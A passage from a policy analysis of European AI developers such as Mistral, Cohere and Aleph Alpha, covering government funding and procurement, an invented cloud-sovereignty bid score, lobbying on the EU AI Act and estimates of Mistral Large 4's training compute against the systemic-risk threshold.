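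The same reasoning won't apply to the merged company for long. Digital Magazin reports that Cohere wants to build models that compete with the best in the world. Cohere has also bought Aisle, a Czech company, and is making Aisle's Prague office its centre for AI cybersecurity. Aisle's systems find and repair software vulnerabilities on their own, and attackers can use such software to find vulnerabilities too.

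### Cohere's safety framework and what will bind the merged company

Cohere published a safety framework in February 2025, as it had promised to do at the Seoul AI summit. The framework focuses on the harms that Cohere considered most likely when businesses use its models. Some come from deliberate misuse, such as writing malware or producing material that sexually exploits children. Others, such as insecure code or discrimination in hiring, can arise in ordinary work. Cohere gave much less weight to biological and chemical weapons, arguing that there was still limited evidence that language models posed such risks.

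This is closer to severe-risk testing than Aleph Alpha's work on explanations, because Cohere's staff deliberately try to make the models cause harm. But Cohere's standard for release is weak, because it treated a new model as acceptable if tests showed no significant deterioration from earlier models. A model that helps with 5% of harmful hacking requests, as its predecessor did, but is ten times better at hacking would pass, even though its help could do far more damage. A fixed limit on capabilities, above which stronger protections are required, would catch this.

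Private installations make the weakness more serious. When a customer runs a model with no outside connection, Cohere can't see misuse or cut off the user, so it has to rely more on tests before release.

The merged company will inherit commitments of very different strength.

| Commitment | Force after the merger |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding for models sold in the EU, wherever the parent company is |
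| Code of Practice | Voluntary; both companies have signed it |
| Guarantees to the German state | Probably enforceable as a contract; the full terms are not public |
| Use of European infrastructure | A public promise by Cohere's finance chief; binding on a customer's behalf only if it is in the contract |
| Cohere's safety framework | Voluntary; Cohere can change it |
| Aleph Alpha's explanations and model documentation | No public commitment to continue beyond what the law requires |

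In their September release, Cohere and Aleph Alpha write about protecting sensitive data and technology, but not about testing models for severe risks or explaining the models' answers. Weinbach's appointment as chief research officer is the best sign that Aleph Alpha's research on explanations will continue, since he would run research for the whole company. But he could leave or lose a budget dispute. A German office that relies on seeing which passages led to an answer should write that function into its contract before Cohere decides which of the two companies' products to keep.

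## What governments fund and buy, and on what conditions

A German office can demand such a function because it pays for the software. A government that supplies capital or computing capacity can also set conditions. France, Germany and the EU support civilian AI in all three ways, though the largest sums are still only planned. The table shows the main programmes as of early December 2026.

| Programme | Sum | Status | Recipient |
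|---|---|---|---|
| Bpifrance's investment in Mistral | not public | completed | Mistral |
| Scaleup Europe Fund's investment in Mistral | not public | completed in September 2026 | Mistral |
| German stake in Cohere | €1 | plan confirmed in November 2026 | Cohere |
| Next Frontier AI competition | €125 million | launched in 2026 | up to ten teams, later three |
| AI gigafactories | about €30 billion, public and private | behind schedule | operators of seven computing centres |
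| French armed forces' framework agreement | not public | announced in January 2026 | Mistral |
| Franco-German project for public administration | not public | announced in November 2025 | Mistral and SAP |
| German preference for sovereign AI | none announced | government plan | European and perhaps Canadian suppliers |
| European Commission's cloud contract | €180 million | awarded in April 2026 | four groups of providers |

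### Capital

The French state owns a small part of Mistral through Bpifrance, its public investment bank, which took part in the funding round that ASML led in 2025. The EU has been an indirect owner since the Scaleup Europe Fund invested in September 2026.

Germany has so far put little money into companies of this kind, and its planned stake in Cohere hardly changes that. Its main programme for new developers is Next Frontier AI, a competition run by SPRIND, the federal agency that funds potentially disruptive technology. CaleaEuropeana.ro's *Germania lansează o competiție de 125 milioane de euro*, citing Euronews, describes three stages over 24 months. Up to ten teams can receive €3 million each in the first stage, up to six €8 million each in the second, and up to three €15.5 million each in the third. If SPRIND fills every place, it will pay out €124.5 million (30 + 48 + 46.5), almost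 all of the €125 million budget.

A team that reaches the end can therefore receive at most €26.5 million. That would pay for one training run like Mistral Large 4's, estimated earlier at roughly $22 million, and leave little for salaries or failed experiments. Mistral's last funding round was 113 times as large. Jano Costard, who coordinates the competition, calls the money only a first step towards billions in private investment. He wants teams to find new approaches instead of copying Anthropic or OpenAI. This is a sensible use of a small budget, since testing an unusual idea costs much less than scaling it up, but the winners will still need investors.

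DC News reported that Germany's strategy of November 2026 set a goal of three leading European laboratories by 2030. The research ministry's roadmap in the Hightech Agenda Deutschland had already included at least three such laboratories, which were to develop new classes of models and systems of AI agents. The competition ends with at most three teams, so every finalist would have to succeed for all three laboratories to come from it.

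Germany wants to secure access to the world's leading models while strengthening European alternatives, mainly by working with France and Canada, according to dts Nachrichtenagentur's *Bundesregierung legt neuen KI-Fahrplan vor* (2026). Mistral is based in France and Cohere in Canada, and Notizie.it's *Germania vuole una nazione sovrana dell’IA entro il 2030* (2026) names Mistral.

### Computing capacity

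The EU's largest planned contribution is the seven AI gigafactories. BusinessLIVE's *Germany plans major AI catch-up*, a Reuters report from July 2025, put EU funding for them at €20 billion, and under a German draft strategy they would be operating by 2027. The newer figure of about €30 billion includes private money, so the public share may not have grown. Chancellor Friedrich Merz wants one of the gigafactories for Germany, according to UA.News' *Germany plans to quadruple AI capacity by 2030*. Member states are still arguing about the funding, so Mistral can't plan its next model around these machines.

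Merz's promise to quadruple German AI capacity by 2030 repeats a target that Digital Minister Karsten Wildberger announced in March. The November strategy also includes it, expressed as growth of 300% over 2025. Public records show that large German data centres had about 26,000 H100 equivalents (a unit based on an older Nvidia chip) in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Germany and Europe's AI sector has strong research but few models* (2026). Quadrupling that would give 104,000, or about 7% of what the United States already had in 2025. Schwarz's planned campus for up to 100,000 chips could supply most of that capacity, so Germany might reach the target with very little public money.

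Germany could also meet its target for data centre capacity without becoming more independent. An American company's data centre would count towards the target just as one owned by Mistral or Schwarz would, but the computer scientist Harald Wehnes objects in Hürriyet Daily News' *Germany vows to double data center capacity by 2030* that US law would still apply to it.

Most of Germany's existing AI computing capacity is publicly operated, but EU state aid rules, which limit subsidies to companies, restrict how firms can use it. The Decoder reports that companies may use public machines only for pre-competitive purposes. A developer could test a new training method on them, for instance, but not run a chatbot for paying customers. The rule protects competitors, but also means that a company needs private capacity by the time it has something to sell.

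Wildberger has not ruled out state help with the first computing capacity for a European frontier model, and he would treat such help as a matter of national security, according to osna.fm's *Wildberger Calls for Self-Sustained European AI Powerhouse Model*. He doesn't want the developer to depend on the state permanently. taz's *Wo Deutschland mit KI punkten könnte* reported that two German ministries signed a letter of intent with Nvidia in October 2026 to develop industrial AI models. The government says the agreement will secure Germany's technological sovereignty. The agreement may well give manufacturers better software, but it also ties them more closely to Nvidia, the supplier that European developers find hardest to replace.

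### Purchasing

Governments can also support a developer by buying from it. German officials speak of the state as an anchor customer, meaning one that commits early and buys enough for a supplier to plan around. The supplier gets revenue without giving up shares, and it can show private buyers that a demanding customer already uses its product.

France has gone furthest with Mistral. In January 2026 its defence ministry announced a framework agreement that gives the armed forces and several public research bodies access to Mistral's models on French infrastructure. For civilian administration, France and Germany have backed a joint project by Mistral and SAP. Mistral AI's *KI für Deutschland* (2025) describes it as a multi-year partnership to deliver "a fully sovereign AI stack for Germany". In a statement published by BMDS, Germany's digital ministry, Wildberger welcomed it as a way to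 build a sovereign digital administration and help European companies grow. These aims can conflict if a foreign product would serve citizens better, because buying it would improve the administration but would not help European companies grow.

By 2030, under the German strategy, 90% of federal authorities are to use at least one AI application in their regular work, and AI agents are to complete some administrative procedures automatically where the law allows. The government wants public contracts and pilot projects to help European suppliers enter the market. It also plans to give sovereign AI priority in procurement, according to The Decoder's *Cohere takes over Aleph Alpha*. Aleph Alpha already had contracts with the digital ministry and the state of Baden-Württemberg, and a source told reporters that these were a major attraction for Cohere. How much Cohere benefits from that priority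 depends on whether officials count a Canadian-owned supplier as sovereign.

The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would set common EU rules for such decisions, with four levels of requirements. Mondaq's *European Commission’s Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* explains that level 1 requires storage and processing on infrastructure in the EU, and level 2 adds demonstrated independence from other countries and openness about the software supply chain. Level 3 requires EU ownership and control, though the Commission could recognise some foreign providers. Level 4 requires full control over the software supply chain, and the Commission thinks only 1% of public services need it.

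For the other 99%, price and performance would still matter most. Techzine's *EU cloud plans in CADA are ambitious, but spare the US* reports that only 15 of the 120 points used to award a contract are meant purely to favour European suppliers, so an American bidder 16 points ahead on the other criteria would still win. In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, Irion and Warso (2026) expect the law to preserve the status quo for a different reason. The proposal treats dependence on foreign providers as an information security risk, and a public body would have to meet the demanding test of protecting "public order" before the stricter levels applied.

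Parliament and the member states were still working on the Cloud and AI Development Act on 18 November, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), and the target for adoption is late 2027. The Commission has meanwhile applied sovereignty criteria to its own purchases, including a six-year, €180 million cloud contract. Its four winners include Schwarz's STACKIT, according to Raconteur's *EU restricts US cloud services plan*. An equal split would give each winner €7.5 million a year, so the contract is worth more to them as a reference than as income.

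### Scoring an invented bid

For that contract, the Commission published both its criteria and its method. Under the European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025), officials first give a bid a level from 0 to 4 on each of eight objectives. The lowest of the eight becomes the level of the whole bid, and officials reject any bid below the minimum, which was level 2 in this tender. They then calculate a score out of 100 to compare the bids that remain:

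score = sum over the eight objectives of (points received / maximum points) × weight.

Suppose a French company offers to run Large 4 for a ministry in its own data centre in Lille. The company's owners and most of its staff are European, but it uses Nvidia chips, and an American contractor maintains the software that controls who can log in. The weights below are the Commission's, while the levels and points are invented.

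| Objective | Main consideration for this bid | Level | Points | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | European owners, some American investors | 3 | 8/10 | 15 | 12 |
| Legal | American contractor is subject to US law | 2 | 7/10 | 10 | 7 |
| Data and AI | Data stays in France, model is French | 3 | 9/10 | 10 | 9 |
| Operational | Company needs American expertise for logins | 2 | 6/10 | 15 | 9 |
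| Supply chain | American chips and contractor | 2 | 3/10 | 20 | 6 |
| Technology | Open weights, some proprietary software | 3 | 6/10 | 15 | 9 |
| Security and compliance | European security team, outside audits | 3 | 8/10 | 10 | 8 |
| Environment | Low-carbon electricity, little recycling | 3 | 6/10 | 5 | 3 |
| **Whole bid** | | **2** | | **100** | **63** |

The bid passes if the tender's minimum is level 2. If the ministry had set the minimum at level 3, officials would have had to reject the bid, even if every rival scored fewer than 63 points.

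The company can gain most by replacing the American contractor, whose involvement limits the bid on three objectives. With a European contractor, the legal score might rise to 9, the operational score to 8 and the supply chain score to 4. The total would then be 70, and the whole bid could reach level 3.

No bidder can currently reach Level 4, the top level. The European Commission acknowledges in its *Cloud Sovereignty Framework Implementation guidance* that Europe's dependence on foreign chips and hardware makes this level irrelevant for now. The supply chain objective has the largest weight, at 20%, but it separates bidders less than that weight suggests because every bidder that uses American chips loses points for the same reason.

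The model's origin has little effect on the score. It is one of four factors under data and AI, so if the four count equally, it is worth 2.5 points out of 100, and a company that replaced Large 4 with the Chinese GLM-5.3 would lose at most that much under this objective. The levels could matter more, because the guidance lists AI designed in the EU among the main requirements for level 3. A buyer that wants a European model should therefore set the minimum at level 3 rather than rely on the score.

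### What the criteria contain on safety

The Commission's framework and guidance contain no test for severe misuse, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. The bid could still score 63 even if the ministry discovered that the model helped users to grow a dangerous virus. There is also no test for loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' instructions and they can't reliably stop it. In these documents, the Commission uses "control" to mean control by foreign companies and governments.

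Under the security criteria, bidders are supposed to report breaches and vulnerabilities promptly. This would cover a stolen database, but nothing in the list covers reporting that the model had written working attack code for a user. Bidders also gain credit for letting EU bodies carry out independent security and compliance audits with full access, but the criteria don't mention outside tests of what the model can do.

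Some of the criteria could still help with safety indirectly. Officials assess whether customers can audit how people use an AI model, and the audit records would help investigators after an incident. A provider that can repair its own software without waiting for a foreign supplier can also fix a dangerous flaw sooner. One criterion covers compliance with data protection, cybersecurity "and other EU frameworks", which an official could read as including the AI Act.

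The Commission can reasonably defend these criteria because it wrote them for cloud services, most of which store files or run ordinary programs. In the explanatory memorandum to its *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), the Commission describes the AI Act as protecting health, safety and fundamental rights, and adds that it "does not cover aspects of sovereignty". One law can cover safety and another sovereignty, but a town hall might take a high sovereignty score as evidence that a product is safe, even though nobody has tested the model for the town hall's intended use.

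Safety would need its own minimum, like the one for sovereignty levels. If it instead counted for 10% of the score, a bidder with no safety tests could make up the lost points through European ownership and better contractors. Someone other than the bidder would also have to check the safety evidence. For sovereignty, the Commission relied on bidders' own declarations and found that verifying them took its staff a lot of work. The proposed law would add conformity assessments and audits, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Outline on the proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*, but these support the sovereignty levels.

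Germany's strategy addresses safety more explicitly. mobiFlip's *Deutschland will zur KI-Nation werden* (2026) lists safe use among the strategy's main fields of action and reports that AI is to remain under human control. But the numerical targets that wallstreet-online's *Deutschland unter KI-Druck* reports cover AI use by companies and authorities, the number of start-ups and AI's contribution to the economy. A civil servant who has to meet these targets gets credit for introducing an AI application even if no one has tested it for severe risks.

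### Investor, customer and regulator

Suppose that in 2028 most German federal offices use a Cohere model and researchers find that it helps outsiders break into government networks. The safest response might be to suspend the model, but the government, as a customer, would then have to explain why offices had stopped processing applications. It would also put at risk the jobs in Heidelberg and Berlin that it had asked for as an investor. Because its one-euro stake leaves it almost no money to lose, the purchases and the promised jobs would influence its decision more than the shares, unless it bought a larger stake.

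The digital ministry already combines these roles. It is a customer of Aleph Alpha, speaks for the government on the stake in Cohere and led the task force behind the November strategy. In July 2026 its spokesman presented public orders and lobbying for looser EU rules as part of the same effort to help European companies, according to dts Nachrichtenagentur's *Digitalministerium hofft langfristig auf europäische KI-Modelle* (2026). Wildberger repeated the call for fewer obligations at the November summit.

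For general-purpose models, however, the European Commission, not the German government, enforces the AI Act. That gives some protection in Cohere's case, since Berlin can lobby the regulator but can't give it orders. It gives less protection in Mistral's case, because the Commission backs a fund that owns part of Mistral. If the Commission also buys Mistral's models, it will regulate, fund and buy from the same company. The risk is smaller if independent managers choose the fund's investments and the officials who supervise AI models have no part in funding or buying them.

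Advisers can have conflicting roles too. Rolf Schumann, co-chief executive of Schwarz Digits, was one of three co-chairs of Germany's Kommission Wettbewerb & Künstliche Intelligenz, an expert commission on competition and AI. In its *Prinzipien*, the commission urged the government to prioritise sovereign data centres and cloud technology. Schwarz Digits sells cloud services from its own data centres. The advice may still be right, and the commission named its members openly, but disclosure doesn't replace a second opinion from people with no commercial interest in the outcome.

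A state with several roles can also make a company safer. As a customer it can demand tests that the law doesn't require, and as an investor it may learn about problems before the public does. It also has good reason to want a model that doesn't leak government files, but less reason to prevent harm to others, such as criminals using the same model to attack a hospital abroad.

The most direct safeguard is a supervisor that doesn't report to the people who invest in AI companies or buy from them. A motion in the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, calls for strong, independent supervisory authorities alongside support for European AI companies. Germany is also setting up an AI safety institute, which has agreed to work with its British counterpart. The institute could test models before the state buys them, provided it can publish results that embarrass a ministry. Publishing the special rights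 in Cohere would also help, because parliament and competitors could see what the government stands to lose.

Even an independent supervisor will hesitate to suspend a model that hundreds of offices can't work without. Ministries can reduce that pressure by keeping a second model ready and practising the switch to it.

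## How European developers influenced EU law and what it requires of them

A supervisor can suspend a general-purpose AI model only on grounds set out in the EU's AI Act. In 2023 Mistral and Aleph Alpha argued that the Act should not regulate such models, but they lost on the main point. Developers of these models have had binding duties since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Mistral's Large 4 probably comes under the strictest of these duties, but neither Mistral nor the Commission appears to have said whether it does.

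### The joint paper of November 2023

The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 as a product safety law. The draft based duties on how software was used, so software that sorts job applications would face strict rules and a spam filter almost none. After ChatGPT appeared, the European Parliament added duties for foundation models, then the name for large models that other companies build into their products.

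In November 2023, with negotiations nearly finished, France, Germany and Italy objected. According to Inquirer Technology's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023), a Reuters report, the three governments wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for these models. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023), which drew on a copy of their paper, reported that they opposed statutory rules, which they considered untested. The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation* explains that signing a code would be voluntary, but the code would bind developers that signed. There would be no sanctions at first.

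A developer that signed such a code and then skipped a safety test it had promised would have broken a binding commitment but faced no fine. A developer that never signed would have had no obligations for the model itself, although a company that built the model into a medical device would still have had to meet the Act's rules for the device. On 28 November, a group of AI experts wrote to the German government that an Act that left out foundation models would be a historic failure.

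### What the record shows about lobbying

Mistral wanted the Act to return to product safety, and Mensch argued for this in public at the time. He said that the danger depends on what a product does, and that companies responsible for their products would demand safe and well-documented models from developers. Jonas Andrulis, then head of Aleph Alpha, made a similar case in Germany.

This works only for some risks. A hospital that builds a tool for summarising records can test whether the tool gets dosages right, but it can't sensibly test whether the underlying model would help a stranger attack a power company. The stranger may also download the model directly, without using anyone's product. Only the model's developer can test for harms of this kind before release.

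Mistral also presented its lobbying as a defence of openness. Mistral (2024) said it had spoken up "to defend openness in AI" because others were using the debate to protect established companies. The same post introduced a licence that banned commercial use without a separate agreement, so Mistral's own openness had limits. When executives at American AI companies warned in September 2026 that AI could threaten humanity's existence, Mensch similarly dismissed the argument as self-serving, according to CNA's *France's Mistral launches AI model it says outperforms some Chinese rivals*. Strict rules do favour companies that can afford large compliance departments, so his suspicion has some basis. But the warning could still be true even if it was self-serving, and Mistral also had money at stake in the rules it opposed.

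The two companies also had unusually good access to their governments. Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, became an adviser to Mistral and a shareholder. In June 2023 he helped organise an open letter in which more than 150 European executives warned that Parliament's draft would damage Europe's competitiveness. That September the French government appointed O and Mensch to its committee on generative AI. In Germany the economy minister, Robert Habeck, publicly welcomed Aleph Alpha's large financing round in early November, less than two weeks before the joint paper became public. Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, later described contacts between the companies and officials in Paris, Berlin and Brussels.

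This evidence shows what the companies wanted, that they could make their case to the right people and that their governments then took a similar position. It is an inference that the companies changed a minister's mind. Germany's digital ministry already preferred to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology, and Italy signed the paper without having a developer comparable to either company. American companies were also lobbying for lighter rules on models. Influence is most plausible in France, where a former digital minister was working for the company that stood to gain, but even there the public evidence is circumstantial.

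### What the final Act kept

Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, and the Act became law in 2024. The three governments got less than they had asked for.

| Joint paper of November 2023 | AI Act |
|---|---|
| Codes of conduct instead of statutory duties | Statutory duties, with a voluntary code as one way to meet them |
| No sanctions at first | Fines, but only from August 2026, a year after the duties began |
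| The same approach for large and small developers | Basic duties for all general-purpose models, with more for those that carry systemic risk |

The EU kept the idea of a code but gave it a weaker role, since a developer that refuses to sign must still obey the law. The year without fines also resembles what the joint paper proposed, but it may not be a concession, because new EU laws often come into force in stages.

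The threshold for systemic risk, 10^25 FLOP of training compute, may have mattered more to Mistral and Aleph Alpha than anything in the table. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI training, names the original GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra among the models that exceeded it. All three came from American companies. In 2023 a European developer could therefore expect to avoid the stricter duties for some time. This outcome suited Mistral, but that doesn't show that Mistral caused it.

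Emmanuel Macron criticised the deal within days, saying that Europe would be regulating things it no longer invented. France and Germany nevertheless joined the other member states in approving the text in February 2024.

### The Microsoft deal and the call for a pause

Later that month, about two weeks before Parliament's final vote, Microsoft announced that it would invest in Mistral and sell its models. Some legislators who had heard that strict rules would hurt independent European companies felt Mistral had misled them. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green who had worked on the Act, said the story about European champions seemed to have been a front for American technology companies.

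The deal shows that Mistral and Microsoft had overlapping interests, but it is poor evidence that Microsoft used Mistral to weaken the Act. Mistral had its own reasons to want lighter rules, and Microsoft's investment was small. Records showing that the two companies coordinated their lobbying, or that French officials knew of the talks when they drafted the joint paper, would be much stronger evidence.

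Mistral tried again to influence the Act in July 2025, a month before the duties for general-purpose models began. Mensch and more than 40 other European executives, including the heads of Airbus and ASML, asked the Commission to pause the Act for two years. They belonged to the EU AI Champions Initiative, which is led by General Catalyst, an investor in both Mistral and Helsing. The executives complained of unclear and overlapping rules. Their request for more time had some merit, because the code meant to explain the new duties was already two months late.

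The Commission refused, and the duties took effect on 2 August as planned. The EU later postponed the separate rules for high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications, which the executives had also requested. Many other companies and several governments had asked for the same thing, so it is unclear how much the letter contributed. Mistral signed the code within days of asking for the pause, which is consistent because a company can oppose a duty and still want the clearest way to meet it.

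### Duties for every general-purpose model

The Act covers a developer, wherever it is based, if it offers a model in the EU under its own name and the model can do a wide range of tasks. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Obligations For GPAI Models Now Applicable*, the Commission's rule of thumb is that a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can produce language, or images or video from text. Aleph Alpha's Pharia meets this test, with training compute of about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Because Aleph Alpha released Pharia before August 2025, it has until August 2027 to make the model comply. Large 4 gets no such extension. The Act does not cover Helsing's drones because it excludes systems that are solely for military use.

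Each developer has four duties:

1. It keeps technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and gives it to the authorities on request.
2. It tells companies that build on the model what the model can and can't do.
3. It follows a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including when owners have reserved their works from data mining.
4. It publishes a summary of the content it used for training.

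The summary is the biggest change for Mistral. The *Mistral Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, a centre that grades developers on disclosure, quotes the company's help page: "We do not communicate on our training datasets". Mistral can't keep to that policy for a model it sells in the EU today. Under the Commission's template, it has to name the main public datasets and the websites that supplied the most text, but it doesn't have to publish the data itself. A newspaper could learn from the summary that Mistral had copied its website, but not which articles.

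When Mistral hosts the Chinese model GLM, these duties fall on Z.ai, which developed GLM and released it under its own name. A customer that trains a model further can also take on duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, it becomes the developer of a new model if the extra training uses more than a third of the original computation. If the Frankfurt hospital trained Large 4 on 300 million tokens of its own letters, it would use about 9 × 10^19 FLOP, some 50,000 times less than the likely threshold.

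### Duties for systemic risk

*Article 51* of the Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) classifies a model as carrying systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission designates it. High-impact capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have them, and it is up to its developer to argue otherwise.

The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or of learning that it will. The Commission expects companies to estimate total compute before a large training run begins, since they have to plan how many chips to use and for how long. A developer can contest the classification in the same notification. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, it can do so by showing either that the model lacks high-impact capabilities or that it has them but still presents no systemic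 risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the stricter duties apply.

Those duties are to test the model, including by deliberately trying to make it cause harm; assess and reduce the risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model against theft and tampering. They apply in addition to the four basic duties and last as long as the model is on the market.

### The Code of Practice

The Act doesn't specify which tests are good enough, but the Code of Practice of July 2025 provides much of the missing detail. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all general-purpose models. The third chapter, on safety and security, applies only to models with systemic risk, and the European Commission (2025) describes it as a set of "concrete state-of-the-art practices".

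Under the safety chapter, a developer first writes a framework that defines levels of risk and the level it will not accept. It must always examine four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large cyberattacks; loss of human control over the model; and harmful manipulation of people. If a model is good at hacking, the developer would measure how much it helps an attacker, have outside experts repeat or extend the tests, compare the result with its own limit and add protections if the risk is too high. The developer reports all this to the Commission's AI Office by the time it releases the model. After release, it must report an incident that seriously disrupts critical infrastructure within two days, and the theft of the model's weights within five.

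This is far more specific than anything the three governments proposed in 2023. Its main weakness is that each developer sets its own limits. A company could define unacceptable risk so narrowly that its model always passes, and the AI Office would then have to argue that the definition breaks the Act.

Smaller companies may comply in simpler ways and can ask the AI Office for help, for example with outside evaluation. The same relief applies to "small mid-caps", firms with fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of at most €150 million or assets of at most €129 million. Mistral's expected revenue of about $1 billion a year is far above the turnover limit, so it no longer qualifies or soon won't. Under EU rules, a company generally loses the status only after two years above the limits.

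By early August 2025, 26 companies had signed the Code, including Mistral, Aleph Alpha, Cohere, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No Chinese developer had signed by then, although Chinese companies publish most of the open models stronger than Large 4. Chinese developers have the same legal duties in the EU, but the Commission will find it harder to get documents from a company in Beijing than from one in Paris.

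If a company signs the Code, the Commission will mainly check whether it keeps to it, though signing doesn't prove that the company complies with the law. A company that hasn't signed has to explain its own methods and should expect more questions.

### What the Commission can do since August 2026

The Commission can now demand documents and require access to a model so that it, or experts it appoints, can test the model. It can order a developer to reduce a serious risk and, in the worst case, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Such an order wouldn't affect copies of an open-weight model that others already have.

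Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Mistral's turnover reached €870 million, roughly the revenue it expects at $1.15 to the euro, the maximum fine would be about €26 million, less than 1% of the money it raised in September. An order to withdraw its flagship model, or a public finding that it had broken safety rules, would harm Mistral much more, because its business depends on ministries trusting it.

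### How much computation Large 4 took

Mistral hasn't published the training compute of Large 4, but it has released enough information to estimate it. Mistral puts the number of Grace Blackwell chips at 3,800. AFP's report in The Straits Times gives 4,000 over two months, as does StartupCafe's *Startup-ul francez Mistral lansează un nou model de inteligenţă artificială*, which relays CNBC. All of these figures probably come from Mistral, so they don't independently confirm one another.

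The Commission's guidelines accept two methods, and an outsider can try both. The first starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × peak speed × time × utilisation.

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. It is always well below 100%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. At a peak of 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second each, 3,800 chips could perform at most 4.9 × 10^25 operations in 60 days. At 30% utilisation, the total is about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and the run crosses the legal threshold after about 41 days. The whole run would stay under the threshold only if utilisation were below about 20%.

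The assumed peak matches Nvidia's specification for 16-bit calculations. The chips are about twice as fast at 8-bit calculations, which some developers now use for part of their training, so the true total could be higher.

The 30% utilisation figure is a reasonable judgement. Meta reported between 38% and 43% for Llama 3, which uses all its weights for every token. Large 4 uses only some of its weights at a time, which tends to lower utilisation because the chips have to exchange more data. DeepSeek built V3 in a similar way, and the chip-hours, active weights and tokens it published imply utilisation of about 35% of the 16-bit peak.

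The two months of training is the least certain figure. Neither report explains how that time was split between learning from text and reinforcement learning, in which the model spends a lot of time producing attempts and the chips work less efficiently. If the chips ran at 30% utilisation for only 45 days, those days alone would give 1.1 × 10^25, just above the threshold. The total could also be higher, because Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique* reported that training was still going on at the preview. Three more weeks on all the chips at 10% utilisation would add about 1.7 × 10^24.

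The second method starts from the model. Training takes about six operations for each active weight and each token of text:

training compute = 6 × active weights × training tokens.

Mistral said the preview had 49 billion active weights. At that size, a training run needs about 34 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP. According to news.at, the model card for the final version lists about 52 billion active weights, which lowers the number of tokens needed to 32 trillion. The table shows how much text would account for the total at different levels of utilisation.

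| Utilisation over 60 days | Training compute | Tokens needed at 52 billion active weights |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.7 × 10^25 | 24 trillion |
| 20% | 1.0 × 10^25 | 32 trillion |
| 30% | 1.5 × 10^25 | 47 trillion |
| 40% | 2.0 × 10^25 | 63 trillion |

Mistral hasn't disclosed how many tokens it used. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion, and Meta trained one of its Llama 4 models on about 40 trillion, so 32 trillion would be ordinary for a large developer and 47 trillion would be high. DeepSeek used only 14.8 trillion for V3. If Mistral used 20 trillion, that part of the training would total 0.6 × 10^25 and the model might be below the threshold. The second method therefore gives a somewhat lower estimate than the first. Reinforcement learning could account for some of the difference, since the simple formula doesn't fully count the attempts a model generates during it.

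When developers give too little information, Epoch AI also identifies models that may have passed 10^25 FLOP by looking for those that score at least as well as the weakest models known to have passed it. Large 4 would be a candidate because it is clearly better than the original GPT-4. But developers have since learned to get more from the same computation, so a good score in 2026 is much weaker evidence that a model passed the threshold than it was in 2023.

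These estimates make it more likely than not that Large 4 used more than 10^25 FLOP, with 1 to 1.5 × 10^25 the most plausible range, but the margin is too small for an outsider to be sure. Mistral can calculate the total from its own records, and the guidelines require only an estimate accurate to within 30%. Further training also counts toward the total, and Mistral planned a major update within two months of the preview, so a model that started just below the threshold could later cross it.

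### Whether the licence counts as open source

The Act exempts free and open-source models from the first two basic duties, which are to write technical documentation and to give information to companies that build on the model. Their developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Models with systemic risk get no exemption.

Large 4's licence, the Mistral Ecosystem Open-Weight License, is a modified MIT licence that reserves the right to sell access to the model as a service. This very probably rules out the exemption, because the Act requires that anyone can access, use, modify and distribute the model. The Commission's guidelines list restrictions that disqualify a model, including requiring a separate commercial licence for particular uses and setting limits based on a user's size. Mistral's *Modified MIT License* (2025), which the company used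 for an earlier model, withheld all rights from companies with more than $20 million in monthly revenue, so it wouldn't qualify either. The newer licence is more generous to a large manufacturer but stricter towards a small hosting company. The guidelines aren't binding on courts, so Mistral could argue that a single exception leaves the model essentially free, but that case would be hard to win because selling access is one of the main commercial uses of a model.

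However, a model doesn't lose the exemption if its developer keeps the training data secret. Liesenfeld (2025), writing for the European Open Source AI Index about Mistral's previous flagship, accused the company of "open-washing" because it had released the weights but not the data. He has a good argument about what open source should mean, but the Act requires less. A developer has to publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, plus the same summary of training content that every other developer must publish.

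The licence makes little difference to Mistral's duties in practice.

| | Licence qualifies as open source | Licence doesn't qualify |
|---|---|---|
| No systemic risk | Copyright policy and training summary | All four basic duties |
| Systemic risk | All four basic duties, plus the stricter ones | All four basic duties, plus the stricter ones |

If Large 4 carries systemic risk, the wording of its licence is irrelevant. If it doesn't, Mistral must produce some extra documentation because of the restriction, though its business customers would ask for much of this anyway. But the restriction also keeps rivals from selling Large 4 as a service without paying.

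### Has anyone classified Large 4?

At the end of October 2026, news.at could not tell from Mistral's documents how the company classified the model. The Commission doesn't appear to have published a classification by early December. The Act requires the Commission to keep a public list of models with systemic risk, but notifications don't have to be public, so Mistral may have sent one without announcing it. If the two months of training ended with the preview on 6 October, training began in early August, and a notification based on the planned computation would have been due by mid-August at the latest.

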